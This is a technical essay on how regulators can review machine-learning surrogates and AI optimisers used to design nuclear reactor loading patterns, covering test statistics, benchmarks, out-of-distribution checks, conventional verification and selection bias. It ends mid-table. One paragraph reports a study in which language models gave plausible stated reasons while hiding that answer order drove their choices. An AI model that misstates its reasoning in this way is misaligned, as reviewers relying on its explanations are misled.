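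The pump study shows how easy such a test can be. The engineers simulated each malfunction at 500 severities, from 0.1 to 50 per cent in steps of 0.1. They then split the samples at random, using 80 per cent for training, 10 per cent for validation and 10 per cent for testing. With steps this small, a test sample at 10.2 per cent severity probably has a nearly identical training sample at 10.1 or 10.3 per cent. The tube leak, which came from outside the original distribution, was a much harder test.

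Cody's objection is especially strong for a design optimiser, because the search by design moves towards unusual patterns with good scores. He also argued that testing a component alone cannot establish the limits within which the whole system works. For the running example, a better test would run the entire search several times and compare the surrogate's values for the winning patterns with the core simulator's.

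A clean test record also has a statistical limit. Suppose the applicant tests the surrogate on 300 patterns, counts a failure whenever it underestimates the peak-power factor by more than 0.03, and finds none. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

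(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p this gives p ≈ 3/n.

For n = 300 the bound is 1 per cent. A surrogate that fails on one pattern in a hundred would still pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the applicant would need 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the applicant defined failure before seeing the results, that the reference values are correct, and that nobody has changed the model since the test. It also assumes that the test patterns are independent of one another. If the 300 patterns are ten slight variations on each of 30 patterns, the bound could be nearer 10 per cent.

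The most doubtful assumption is that the test patterns represent the patterns people will use the model on. If 2 per cent of them meet every limit, as in Kim and colleagues' run, then only about seven of the 300 are patterns an applicant might submit. With no failures in those seven, the failure rate for such patterns could still be as high as about 35 per cent, so the tests give little assurance. This bound also assumes that patterns are drawn at random, but the submitted pattern is the one that scored best out of 10,000, and part of its score may be due to error.

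### Error by region: the critical heat flux benchmark

An average error can hide large errors in part of the design space, so the file should report the error for each region. The best public example in nuclear engineering is a critical heat flux benchmark run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA).

Critical heat flux is the rate of heat transfer through a surface at which boiling water stops cooling it properly. Above that rate, the surface temperature rises sharply, the metal oxidises faster and a fuel rod may fail. A loading pattern that concentrates power in one place brings the hottest rod closer to this point. Engineers mostly predict critical heat flux with formulas and tables fitted to expensive experiments, so a learned model is an alternative to other fits to data, not to a detailed physics code.

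*Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) presents preliminary results from the first phase of the exercise. Participants trained their models on 24,579 measurements that the NRC had made public. The measurements came from 59 sources over 60 years, all in uniformly heated vertical tubes. The organisers received 48 models from 31 institutions, including the NRC, the French nuclear regulator and the fuel supplier Framatome. About two-thirds were neural networks, and most of the others used decision trees.

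The organisers then tested the models on 560 measurements that the participants had not seen. About 250 of these were outside the training range, in wider tubes or at higher flow rates. The organisers also compared the models with a standard lookup table from 2006.

| Test data | Error of the best models, compared with the lookup table |
|---|---|
| Public database | Up to 3 to 5 times lower |
| Blind data within the training range | Up to 2 to 3 times lower |
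| Blind data, tubes wider than 16 mm (219 points) | Up to 2 times lower |
| Blind data, mass flux above 8,000 kg/m²s (34 points) | No comparison possible |

The best models beat the table wherever the organisers could compare them, but by less on unfamiliar data. The comparison on the public data is weaker evidence than it looks, because both the models and the table were fitted to those data. The ratios don't give the size of the errors, since the table's own accuracy varies between regions. The organisers also compared each model's performance inside and outside the training range, and report that the models did significantly worse outside it, as expected. Neural networks got worse particularly in wide tubes. Tree-based models seemed to extrapolate better, and the organisers concluded that some models can extrapolate reasonably well.

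That last result needs care because an ordinary decision tree cannot continue a trend beyond its data, so it repeats a value from the edge. If it predicts well beyond the data, the likely reason is that critical heat flux doesn't change much just past the edge, and a reviewer could not assume the same of another quantity.

The organisers' other test is easier to run and perhaps more useful to a reviewer. They asked participants to vary one input, such as tube diameter or pressure, while holding the others fixed. Most models gave curves with no obvious overfitting, but a few gave the same output whatever the input's value. The models' predictions of the effects of flow and steam content were mostly similar where there were data, but differed widely where there were none, including in gaps inside the overall training range.

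A design can lie "within the training range", as reviewers are commonly assured, and still have no training data near it. The organisers used a convex hull, the smallest envelope without dents that encloses all the data, to decide which blind points counted as interpolation. This test doesn't measure how close a point is to the data, so a reviewer should ask for the distance from the design to the nearest training patterns and the model's errors on them.

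The one-input test would also work for the surrogate. The applicant could raise the enrichment of one fresh assembly in small steps and plot the predicted peak. A sudden jump, or a peak that falls as the hottest assembly gets more fissile material, would need an explanation.

The benchmark does not yet support using a learned model in a reactor safety analysis. Its first phase covered single tubes heated uniformly, but reactor fuel consists of bundles of rods heated unevenly along their length. *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data for Phase II* (2025) collects measurements for uneven heating. According to OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*, the full report on the first phase is due at the end of 2026. Participants in the second phase have until September 2027 to submit results for unevenly heated tubes and ring-shaped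 channels. Rod bundles come after that. Le Corre and colleagues list "assessment for reactor safety analysis" among the plans for the bundles, followed by a question mark.

### Uncertainty estimates and unfamiliar inputs

Some models attach an uncertainty to each prediction. A common method is to train several networks from different random starting points and measure how far their predictions spread. Even when the spread is narrow, the networks may all be making the same mistake, because they learned from the same data. If those data came from a core simulator, the spread doesn't measure how far the simulator's results differ from the real core's behavior.

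The applicant can check whether the estimates are calibrated by counting how often the true value falls inside the stated interval. Intervals labelled 95 per cent should contain it 95 per cent of the time. An overall count can mislead in the same way as an average error, because the submitted pattern may well be an unusual one, and the intervals may be less reliable for unusual patterns. For example, if the intervals contain the true value in 98 per cent of familiar patterns and 68 per cent of unusual ones, and one pattern in ten is unusual, the overall figure is still 95 per cent.

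Another safeguard is to detect inputs unlike the training data, known as out-of-distribution detection. Edward Chen, a member of the public who commented on the NRC's draft plan, called such detection "absolutely required" for trusting a model's predictions. He claimed, without giving a source, that accuracy typically drops by 30 to 40 per cent in real applications. The NRC replied that it would consider the topic when it developed its framework and could not judge systems before anyone had submitted them.

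Chen's example of a detection method was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data, allowing for the spread of each variable and the correlation between them. For two variables it is

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the number of standard deviations by which each variable differs from its average, and ρ is the correlation between the two.

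Suppose the fresh fuel in the training patterns has an average enrichment of 4.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each fresh assembly has on average 80 rods containing burnable absorber, with a standard deviation of 20. Designers usually add absorber when they raise enrichment, so let the correlation be 0.9. Now take two new patterns, both with an enrichment of 4.6 per cent, which is two standard deviations above average:

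- Pattern A has 120 absorber rods per fresh assembly, also two standard deviations above average. Its distance is √(0.8/0.19), or about 2.1.
- Pattern B has 40 absorber rods, two standard deviations below average. Its distance is √(15.2/0.19), or about 8.9.

If the data follow a two-variable normal distribution, 95 per cent of them lie within a distance of about 2.4, so A is ordinary and B is far outside. Both would have passed a check on each variable separately. B is also the greater physical concern, because it combines highly enriched fuel with little absorber to hold down its power.

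The measure has several limitations. It treats the data as a single oval cloud. If the training patterns form two separate groups, one for each fuel type, a point halfway between them has a distance near zero even though no training pattern resembles it. The measure also covers only the variables it includes. Two patterns with the same average enrichment and absorber have the same distance, even if one has all its fresh fuel together in the middle. Distance also doesn't measure error. A model can be wrong about a familiar pattern or right about a strange one, so a short distance removes only one reason to doubt a prediction.

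### Versions and repeat runs

The file should identify the exact version of the model that made the recommendation, along with its training data, its settings and the software around it. Otherwise the reviewer may be reading test results for a different model.

Chen distinguished three ways of managing a model as a plant changes. The developers can lock it, replace it with a new locked version from time to time, or let it learn continuously. Chen considered continuous learning "incredibly dangerous". A locked model is the easiest to review, but he thought it would certainly become irrelevant as the plant aged. The NRC agreed that performance could degrade but did not accept that it always would.

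Design is an easier case than plant operation because a recommendation happens once. The applicant can lock the surrogate for the whole search and retrain it before the next cycle. Retraining can still lead to what Chen called version contradiction, in which an earlier and a later model disagree. If the retrained surrogate gives 1.62 for the pattern that the old one scored at 1.58, the newer value isn't necessarily right, but the difference shows that the surrogate's prediction can shift by 0.04, more than half the margin of 0.07.

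The three regulators' paper raises a related concern that a single error in a tool could affect every plant using the same version. If an error is found at one plant, good version records allow the regulator to find the others.

An applicant can test reproducibility in two ways. If repeating the search with the same random numbers gives the same pattern, that shows the records are complete. The pattern may still be bad, because a faulty program will repeat its faults exactly. If runs with different random numbers end in very different patterns with similar scores, the recommendation was one of many the software could have made. That matters more to a British inspector asking about safer options than to an NRC reviewer.

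Repeating the model's run exactly may be impossible if the applicant used a commercial language model that its supplier has since changed or withdrawn. In that case, the applicant should at least have kept the instructions it gave the model and the files the model returned.

### A mock submission and the questions it raised

The mock application that Argonne prepared for the NRC and Sandia evaluated gives some idea of what reviewers would ask in practice. Vilim and colleagues describe its subject as a sodium purification system at an Argonne test facility for advanced-reactor equipment. The software compares sensor readings with a physics-based model calibrated on training data. When the two diverge, it calculates which component or sensor is most likely faulty, starting from an assumed probability for each fault. This software is much easier to inspect than a large neural network.

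Sandia evaluated the submission in two steps. It first decided whether the submission was ready for review, using four levels of completeness for each of five qualities: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. For example, a model tested only on a broad benchmark reaches the second level for performance, and one tested on the specific task reaches the third. The transparency scale runs from a black box to a system that the user has an accurate mental model of.

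The second step was the safety evaluation, which used the same five headings and led to requests for additional information. Many of these requests have close equivalents for the surrogate.

| Sandia's question about the monitoring system | Equivalent question about the surrogate |
|---|---|
| How did the developers divide the data for training, tuning and testing? | Did near-identical patterns end up on both sides of the split? |
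| How did they verify the physics-based parts? | Which simulator produced the training data, and is it validated for these patterns? |
| How does accuracy vary with each input? | How does the error vary with enrichment, absorber and the position of fresh fuel? |
| What happens if a faulty sensor is removed? | What happens if the burnup of a reused assembly is wrong? |
| How can users check that the uncertainty estimates are calibrated? | How often did the simulator's value fall inside the surrogate's interval for patterns near the limit? |
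| How will users decide that the system needs recalibrating? | Which changes to the fuel require retraining and a new set of tests? |

Vilim and colleagues list the themes of the requests but give no verdict on the submission, so readers have to infer what it lacked from the questions. Sandia also asked what performance the system had to reach before deployment, how the developers had set the threshold for detecting a fault and the starting probabilities, and how the software would fit into existing maintenance procedures. Argonne seems to have explained how the software worked more fully than how a plant would decide to rely on it. The team drew a similar lesson, advising developers to think about deployment during the research and evaluators to pay close attention to it.

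Sandia's questions about detection thresholds and maintenance procedures do not carry over to a tool used only in design.

The team thought that the accuracy required of a model should depend on the model's effect on the safety of the system, but left this for future work. The required accuracy is easier to determine for a design than for a monitoring system, where the link between accuracy and safety is complicated. For the loading pattern, it follows from the margin of 0.07. If the surrogate can underestimate the peak by that much for patterns like the submitted one, its result doesn't show that the pattern meets the limit, even if its average score is good.

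### Explanations as evidence

An applicant may also offer an explanation of why the model gave its answer. A common form is a feature attribution, which assigns each input a contribution to the prediction. Suppose the surrogate predicts an average peak of 1.70 across the training patterns and 1.58 for the submitted one. An attribution might divide the difference of −0.12 into −0.08 for the absorber, −0.06 for the position of the fresh fuel and +0.02 for the fuel's enrichment.

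Attributions can show that a model relies on something it should not. The heated length of the tube may be an example in the critical heat flux data. Le Corre and colleagues point out that length correlates clearly with critical heat flux in the database but does not cause it, and nearly all the submitted models use length as an input. If an attribution gave length a large share, a reviewer would know that the model might fail in equipment where the correlation doesn't hold.

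A sensible attribution is weaker evidence. A surrogate can rely on all the right inputs and still be wrong by 0.05. When two inputs rise and fall together, as enrichment and absorber do in the example above, the method may also divide the credit between them rather arbitrarily. Hartung, Whelan and colleagues (2025), in *Is regulatory science ready for artificial intelligence?*, ask which model to trust when several use different features and perform equally well. A reviewer cannot answer that from an attribution without some outside knowledge of the physics.

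There is also the question of whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model actually did. Cody raised this at the 2022 meeting when he asked of explanation methods, "how do we even know that method's working?" Researchers test faithfulness in several ways:

- They change the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and check that the prediction moves more than when they change the others. The altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the result harder to interpret.
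- They replace the model's learned weights with random numbers. The explanation should then change completely. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that for some widely used methods it hardly changed.
- They train a model to depend on a known irrelevant cue and check whether the explanation reveals it.

A language model can give its reasons in easily read sentences, but these reasons are harder to trust. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models, which are now old, often switched to the first option on the new questions, gave plausible reasons for it, and hardly ever mentioned the order of the answers.

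A stated reason can still be useful as a claim about the design. Suppose a language model proposes a pattern, with the stated reason that keeping two fresh assemblies apart lowers the peak. An engineer can move them together in the core simulator and see whether the peak rises. If it does, the reason is true of the core, though the test doesn't show that this was why the model produced the pattern. The simulation result matters more to the reviewer than the stated reason, because the reviewer is deciding about the core.

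The NEA's RegLab project, in which regulators, operators and technology developers work through a hypothetical case, examined how far reviewers can rely on explanations. Its first cycle concerned AI for detecting anomalies in live plant data. About 30 people attended a workshop on it in Toronto in October 2025, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. They worked from a mock safety case, as the Argonne and Sandia teams did.

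OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* says the participants concluded that explainability was essential for justifying such a system but insufficient by itself for uses with high safety implications. They wanted quantifiable, auditable justifications and wanted to keep defence in depth, the use of several independent barriers so that safety never depends on one. The American Nuclear Society reports that they were firmest about this when they considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits. The running example is similar, because the search has used up margin that a human designer might have left.

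The reasoning behind this seems sound. An explanation may help an engineer find an error, but it doesn't limit the consequences of an error that nobody finds. It can also make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. A separate physics calculation can catch an error that everyone missed in the explanation, unless the calculation contains the same error.

The participants emphasized the data as much as explanations. They suggested independent verification of the data, records that let an auditor trace the data to their source, and tight boundaries to keep the software within the conditions it was trained on. For the surrogate, an auditor could rerun a few training patterns in the core simulator and compare the results with the values in the file.

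## Checking the recommended design with conventional engineering analysis

An applicant can avoid many of the questions about its surrogate by keeping the surrogate's numbers out of the safety analysis. It then has to show by conventional analysis that the submitted pattern meets its limits. Conventional analysis means established calculation or testing methods that don't depend on the machine-learning system. US nuclear rules already require this kind of check on safety-related designs.

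### What Criterion III accepts as verification

The requirement is in Criterion III of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50. CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50*, a copy of the regulation from August 2026, gives three examples of verification: a design review, an alternate or simplified calculation, and a testing programme. Other methods are allowed, because the list is introduced by "such as". The criterion explicitly covers reactor physics, so it applies to a loading pattern.

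In a design review, engineers read the design looking for wrong assumptions, missed requirements and implausible results. They may well notice a wrong coolant temperature, but they are unlikely to notice that a power peak is 2 per cent too low, which a second calculation can show. Testing gives the most direct evidence, but a company that relies on a test instead of other checks must test a prototype under the most adverse design conditions. For a reactor core that would mean an accident, so the applicant depends mainly on calculation, and its measurements of the actual core come from normal operation.

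The verifiers must not be the original designers, but they may work for the same company. Appendix B dates from 1970 and was written on the assumption that designers are people. If software picked the pattern, it is sensible to treat the engineers who set up the search as the designers, because they chose the score and the limits. Having different people is not enough, though, because a colleague from another department who reruns the surrogate will get 1.58 again from the same network and inputs.

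Reviewers can use conventional analysis whoever or whatever produced the design, because the power in each rod depends on what fuel is in the core and where it sits. Engineers have compared core simulators with operating reactors for decades and know roughly how wrong the simulators tend to be. Nobody can know this about a surrogate model that the applicant has just trained. A reviewer needs neither access to the network nor training in machine learning, and the applicant can replace its optimiser before the next reload without starting the safety argument again. A passed check may still be misleading, for example if the checking code shares an error with the search, but for most purposes conventional analysis provides the best evidence a reviewer can get.

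The licensing overhaul that the NRC proposed in July 2026 includes an optional alternative to the quality rules in Appendix B. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the alternative would set performance-based criteria, apply them in a graded way, and remove NRC oversight of suppliers "when appropriate". Removing that oversight could matter where a supplier provides both the optimiser and the analysis that checks it. Public comments closed on 31 August.

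### Preparing and recalculating the pattern

Before the check starts, the applicant freezes the design. It fixes the position of all 157 assemblies, the enrichment and absorber in the fresh ones and the burnup of the reused ones, and records which versions of the codes it will use. Search software can find a slightly better pattern at any time, but Criterion III requires design changes to be controlled to the same standard as the original design, so a late swap of two assemblies means repeating the check. The verifier should also redraw the core map from the code's input file and compare it with the submitted drawing, in case two assemblies are in each other's positions in the file.

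Some of the inputs are forecasts. The American Nuclear Society describes a reload that takes about a year, from setting the design goals to preparing the start-up plan, at a plant that refuels every two years. The previous cycle is still running for much of that time, so the designers have to estimate how depleted the reused assemblies will be when that cycle ends.

The verifier then confirms that the pattern lies within the code's validated range. A design can easily fall outside the range covered by a single benchmark. In *Modeling and Simulation Needs and Capabilities for Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Palamone and colleagues compare three core simulators for a project on automated reload design at Idaho National Laboratory, using a benchmark based on the first cycle of Watts Bar Unit 1. That core had fuel at three enrichments between 2.11 and 3.10 per cent, and all five test cases describe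 the start of the cycle. The same presentation includes an example of a core with fresh fuel at 4.8 per cent next to assemblies that have already been through one or two cycles. The Watts Bar comparison alone would not validate a code for that core. The established simulators have been validated against much more than this benchmark, but the verifier still has to find the validation cases that resemble the submitted pattern.

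The range will matter more if fuel changes. The NRC's July proposal would also make it easier to license fuel enriched above 5 per cent, and power reactors have presumably provided less experience with such fuel to compare a code with.

With the range confirmed, the applicant recalculates the pattern using an approved core simulator, usually in two stages. A lattice code calculates how neutrons behave in each type of assembly. A nodal code, which divides the core into blocks, then uses those results to calculate the power throughout the core. In Choi and colleagues' full-power case, the commercial lattice code CASMO-4 took about 11 minutes and the nodal code SIMULATE-3 took 7 seconds. VERA-CS, a high-fidelity code that models neutron transport across the whole core, took 45 hours of processor time.

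At that rate, VERA-CS would need about 51 years of processor time to score the 10,000 candidates in the running example, but only 45 hours to check the chosen pattern. An applicant can therefore use a much better calculation for the check than for the search.

The NRC approves a simulator only for its intended application, so one approved for ordinary fuel may need further review before an applicant uses it for a new type of fuel.

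The July proposal would relax this too. Nuclear News reports that licensees could make some changes to methods without the NRC review now required, provided they adopted an acceptable programme for verifying and validating methods and handling their uncertainty. If the final rule keeps that provision, a licensee might be able to introduce a surrogate into its safety analysis under its own programme, and an NRC inspector would have to judge the programme instead of the surrogate.

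### The uncertainty allowance and the margin

Suppose that the approved simulator also gives a peak-power factor of 1.58. The simulator has errors of its own, so the applicant adds an uncertainty allowance, an amount that covers the method's known error, before comparing the result with the limit. With an allowance of 4 per cent,

1.58 × 1.04 = 1.643

which is below 1.65, so the pattern passes. The margin that looked like 0.07 is now 0.007. The largest calculated value that could pass is 1.65 ÷ 1.04, or about 1.586. If the simulator had given 1.59, the result would have been 1.654 and the pattern would have failed.

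Engineers set the allowance by comparing the code's results with measurements. A common standard is a 95 per cent bound at 95 per cent confidence, often written 95/95, which means engineers are 95 per cent confident that the calculated value plus the allowance will equal or exceed the true value in at least 95 per cent of cases. The percentage of cases accounts for the scatter in the code's errors, while the confidence level accounts for the possibility that the engineers happened to measure cases where the code was more accurate than usual.

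If the errors follow a normal distribution, the allowance is

allowance = b + k × s

where b is the average amount by which the code underestimates the measurements, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and k is a multiplier that falls as the number of comparisons rises. For the running example, let b be zero and s be 1.8 per cent.

| Number of comparisons | k | Allowance | 1.58 with the allowance | Result against 1.65 |
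|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.911 | 5.2% | 1.663 | Fails |
| 30 | 2.220 | 4.0% | 1.643 | Passes |
| 100 | 1.927 | 3.5% | 1.635 | Passes |

The core, the code and the scatter are the same in every row. An applicant with only ten comparisons knows less about the code's error, so it has to reject the pattern. A longer record of comparisons lets the applicant claim a smaller allowance.

Engineers can set the allowance without assuming a normal distribution by using the largest underestimate in 59 independent comparisons. The chance that all 59 fall among the 95 per cent of cases with the smallest underestimates is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent, so engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the allowance covers at least 95 per cent of cases. The same arithmetic applies to a surrogate that passes all its tests.

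In practice, an allowance usually combines several components. Detectors in a working reactor measure conditions at certain positions, not the power of every rod, so engineers need other experiments to estimate the error in inferring rod power from those measurements. The reviewer should ask which components the 4 per cent includes and whether the limit of 1.65 already contains some of them, since the applicant should neither omit a component nor count it twice. The cores used in the comparisons also have to resemble the submitted pattern, because an allowance based on cores with well-separated fresh assemblies may be too small for a core that puts them side by side.

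Limits normally leave some margin before the point of damage, and the accident analyses make further pessimistic assumptions, so the 95 per cent does not mean that the core has a 5 per cent chance of damaging its fuel.

### Other limits, changed inputs and a second code

Besides peak power, the applicant has to check the local heat flux, the boron concentration, the burnup of the fuel and the shutdown margin, which is the ability of the control rods to stop the chain reaction even if the most effective one sticks. These checks have to cover the whole cycle, because the hottest fuel rod may be in a different assembly once the burnable absorber has gone. Each limit needs an allowance suited to the quantity it restricts. The three patterns from Ivanov and colleagues' search were all within 1 per cent of their limits, so a 4 per cent allowance would put them over both peaking limits, unless those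 limits already included one.

Checking some limits requires other codes. The reload platform that Choi and colleagues describe passes the core design to a fuel-performance code, which calculates temperatures and pressures inside the rods, and to a system code, which calculates how the whole plant behaves in an accident. They compared two fuel-performance codes with rod experiments from the Halden test programme. One of the codes, TRANSURANUS, somewhat overestimated the temperature at the centre of the fuel in one experiment and predicted it well in the other. An overestimate is a safe error when checking a temperature limit, but a reviewer can't assume that the code will always overestimate.

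The applicant then varies the inputs. Suppose the previous cycle ends 20 days early. The reused assemblies then have more fissile material left than the designers forecast, the calculated peak rises from 1.58 to 1.59, and the same pattern now fails. The applicant could change the pattern, or set a minimum length for the previous cycle and recalculate if the plant shuts down sooner. Other inputs worth varying include the enrichment and absorber content, within manufacturing tolerances, and the temperature and flow of the coolant.

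If the applicant checks the chosen pattern with the same simulator used to train the surrogate, it will find the surrogate's errors but repeat the simulator's. An independent code can expose the simulator's errors, especially if it models the core differently. SIMULATE-3 and the NRC's PARCS are both nodal codes, which divide the core into large blocks, and they simplify it in broadly similar ways. VERA-CS does not use such blocks, so its agreement with SIMULATE-3 would be better evidence than PARCS's that the simplification had not distorted the results.

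Finally, the applicant plans measurements to compare with its predictions. One early measurement is the boron concentration at which the reactor, hot but producing almost no power, just sustains a chain reaction. For the first cycle at Watts Bar Unit 1, with the control rods withdrawn, Choi and colleagues give it as 1,291 parts per million. A large difference between prediction and measurement would suggest that the loaded core differs from the one the applicant analysed, or that the code modelled it inaccurately. As the reactor's power rises, detectors in the core show whether power is distributed as predicted. The applicant should record the predictions and the acceptable differences beforehand, and the regulator may make such measurements a condition of approval.

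### The NRC's own calculations and BALTO

A reviewer who doubts the applicant's result, or thinks the margin is too small, can run a confirmatory calculation. The NRC's two main codes for this are PARCS, which calculates the neutron behaviour and power in the core, and TRACE, which calculates the flow, temperature and boiling of the coolant around the plant. Engineers couple the codes to analyse accidents because each result affects the other. When the water heats up, it becomes less dense, which changes the power and therefore the water temperature.

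Preparing a plant model takes time, so the NRC keeps standard ones. By 2021 it had coupled models for 12 major plant types, five of them boiling-water reactors, according to Hudson and colleagues. They described this as a shift away from building a plant-specific model in response to each application. They also gave high uncertainty and low margin as reasons to seek more confidence in a licensee's results, and this loading pattern has a very low margin. Because a generic model represents a typical plant, the reviewer would still have to enter the applicant's fuel and loading pattern before using it to check the 1.58.

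Suppose PARCS gives 1.60 for the submitted pattern. This differs from the applicant's figure by 1.3 per cent, well within the 4 per cent allowance, but adding the same allowance to 1.60 gives 1.664, which is over the limit. The reviewer can't simply replace the applicant's number, because PARCS has its own errors and its own allowance. Instead, the reviewer can ask the applicant to explain the difference, starting with whether both calculations used the same burnup for the reused assemblies. If the applicant's code tends to underestimate peaks in patterns like this one, the 4 per cent allowance is too small.

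This work requires people who know the codes, and the NRC has already lost many of its experienced staff. FedScoop reported that the White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 full-time employees. With fewer analysts, the agency may be able to run its own calculations for fewer applications.

The same need for models led to BALTO. To simulate an accident in a boiling-water reactor, engineers must start from a realistic model of the core at a known stage of its cycle. In 2021, Hudson and colleagues described a plan to generate such cycles automatically. They were still asking whether this was feasible, and they kept traditional methods as a fallback.

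In November 2024, Lamb gave BALTO's full name, Boiling Water Reactor Autonomous Learning Tasks Optimizer, and described the tool as still in development. In July 2025, Hudson, Yarsky and Tehrani published their conference paper on boiling-water reactor cycles with Southern Nuclear staff. The American Nuclear Society lists 16 authors, ten of whom work for Blue Wave AI Labs, which makes tools for managing reactor cores. The paper's subject closely matches BALTO's original aim, so it probably describes BALTO or work that came out of it, though the title doesn't use the name. The NRC does not appear to have announced since then that the tool is finished or that reviewers use it.

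Even a finished BALTO could help a reviewer only indirectly, by supplying a plausible core for an accident model. The reviewer would still need PARCS or another physics code to check whether a submitted pattern meets its limits.

### An AI-designed structure in a classification review

The fullest published account of outside review of an AI-generated design comes from shipping and offshore engineering. In August 2026, Yu, Tao and colleagues reported in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* that their system had designed a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt wind turbine. They said the design satisfied every item in a review by the China Classification Society (CCS) and received approval in principle.

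The system is a closed loop, meaning that it uses the result of each engineering calculation to decide what to do next. A language model chooses which program to run, but conventional programs do the calculations. The work has four phases:

1. The language model turns written requirements, including the sea conditions at the site and the classification rules, into a structured specification.
2. A structural program removes material that carries little load and adds it where stress is high. The system scales the resulting layout up to the size of the turbine, adjusts the thickness and diameter of the steel members to save weight, and simulates the foundation in wind and waves. If a calculation fails or the design exceeds a limit, it changes the settings or the design and tries again.
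3. The system produces drawings and a design report.
4. An "Automated Reviewer" scores the design, and the system stops only if the score is high enough.

The score is a weighted average of five marks out of 100:

S = 0.15 × capacity + 0.30 × steel use + 0.25 × cost + 0.15 × constructability + 0.15 × fatigue life

A design needs an overall score of at least 85 and at least 60 on every criterion. The selected design scored 91. Yu and colleagues call this a test of certifiability, but capacity, steel and cost make up 70 per cent of the score, and a design with the minimum mark for fatigue could still score 94 overall. The simulations in the second phase do more to check safety. Among other things, the platform must tilt no more than 5 degrees on average in operation, the load on each member must stay within its strength, and fatigue damage must stay within a limit that includes a safety factor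 of three.

One success with CCS can't show that the threshold of 85 faithfully predicts professional judgement, though Yu and colleagues argue that it does. They submitted only their highest-scoring design, so nobody knows whether CCS would have turned down a design that scored 75. They describe 85 as the 90th percentile among existing projects that had passed regulatory review, so most of those projects passed despite scoring lower. The team also scored 11 existing projects against classification rules and found a rank correlation of 0.717 with the Automated Reviewer's scores, which suggests that the two scores tend to agree but does not establish a pass mark.

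The CCS review is better evidence about the design than about the score. The panel asked three rounds of questions, first on the design rationale and stability, then on strength and fatigue, and finally on the moorings and extreme conditions. As Yu and colleagues describe them, none of the rounds concerned the language model. The panel could judge the foundation by the same kinds of drawings and calculations a human team would have submitted. The system's records helped the team answer because the team could use them to trace a questioned number to the calculation that produced it.

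The team also revised the design in response to the questions, so the design CCS approved was not exactly the one the software had selected. The team's account doesn't make clear how much of the revision people did. It also doesn't mention any calculation by CCS itself, so in Criterion III's terms the process looks more like a design review than an alternate calculation. All these details come from the developers, who report that their design uses 8.1 per cent less steel than the foundation they compared it with. They are applying for patents, and one of them is the chief scientist of the project that foundation belongs to.

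Approval in principle confirms that a concept meets the relevant rules and is sound enough to develop further. It does not replace approval of the detailed design, inspection during fabrication or final classification. The system cannot yet produce weld maps or plans for lifting the structure in the yard, and people would have to do all the detailed design. Yu and colleagues also say that tests on a full-scale prototype are still needed to support any claim that the foundation would survive a typhoon.

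## What a conventional check cannot establish

The main test of a loading pattern is a calculation, and calculations have errors. A search that ranks thousands of patterns by calculated value tends to pick one whose errors happen to make it look better than it is, so the pattern can pass a proper check and still exceed its limit. Because of this selection effect, the route to a design can matter even after somebody has tested it, contrary to what Golchert argued. Other problems could go undetected even if the calculation were perfect, for example because nobody thought to write down the relevant criterion.

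### How selection makes the winner look too good

A pattern can have a low calculated peak because its power is evenly distributed or because the code underestimates the peak. When a large search selects a pattern for its low calculated peak, the low value is usually due partly to each.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the effect in decision analysis, where people rank options by estimated value. In its example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options each have a true value of zero, and their estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates still averages 0.85. The effect shrinks when the true values differ, because they then have more influence on which option ranks highest. A correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) put the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values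 are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. The original paper had given 0.22 for the first case because of a simulation error.

To apply this to the loading pattern, suppose that the search ranks candidates only by peak-power factor, and express all differences as percentages. For each candidate,

calculated value = true value + error

The true values have a standard deviation of t across the candidates. The errors average zero and have a standard deviation of s. Assume that both follow normal distributions, and that the errors are independent of one another and of the true values. The winner's optimism is the amount by which its calculated peak is too low, and its expected size follows in three steps:

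1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the calculated values have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²).
2. The lowest of N calculated values lies on average m × √(s² + t²) below the mean, where m is the expected maximum of N standard normal values (by symmetry, the expected minimum is −m). For N = 10,000, m is about 3.85.
3. Errors supply a fraction s²/(s² + t²) of the variance, and for normal distributions they account on average for the same fraction of any candidate's distance from the mean.

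Multiplying the distance by the fraction gives

expected optimism = s² × m / √(s² + t²)

In Case A, the applicant searches with a surrogate whose errors relative to the core simulator have s = 1 per cent. The simulator's values for the candidates have t = 2 per cent, so the expected optimism is 3.85/√5, or 1.7 per cent. When the applicant runs the winning pattern through the simulator, it should expect about 1.61 instead of 1.58. With the 4 per cent allowance this becomes 1.67, so the pattern fails the conventional check before anyone has ordered the fuel.

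In Case B, the applicant searches with the simulator itself, whose errors relative to the real core have s = 2 per cent. With t = 2 per cent again, the expected optimism is 4 × 3.85/√8, or 5.4 per cent. If the winner's calculated factor is 1.58, its expected true factor is about 1.67, above the limit of 1.65. Rerunning the simulator returns 1.58 again, because the code and inputs are the same. The applicant adds its 4 per cent to get 1.643, and the design passes.

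The allowance fails in Case B because engineers derived it from designs that nobody had selected for a low calculated peak. The chance that the simulator underestimates the peak by more than 4 per cent is about 2 per cent for an unselected design, but about 85 per cent for the winner in Case B.

Most of the damage happens early in the search, as the expected optimism for different numbers of candidates shows.

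| Candidates | m | Case A | Case B |
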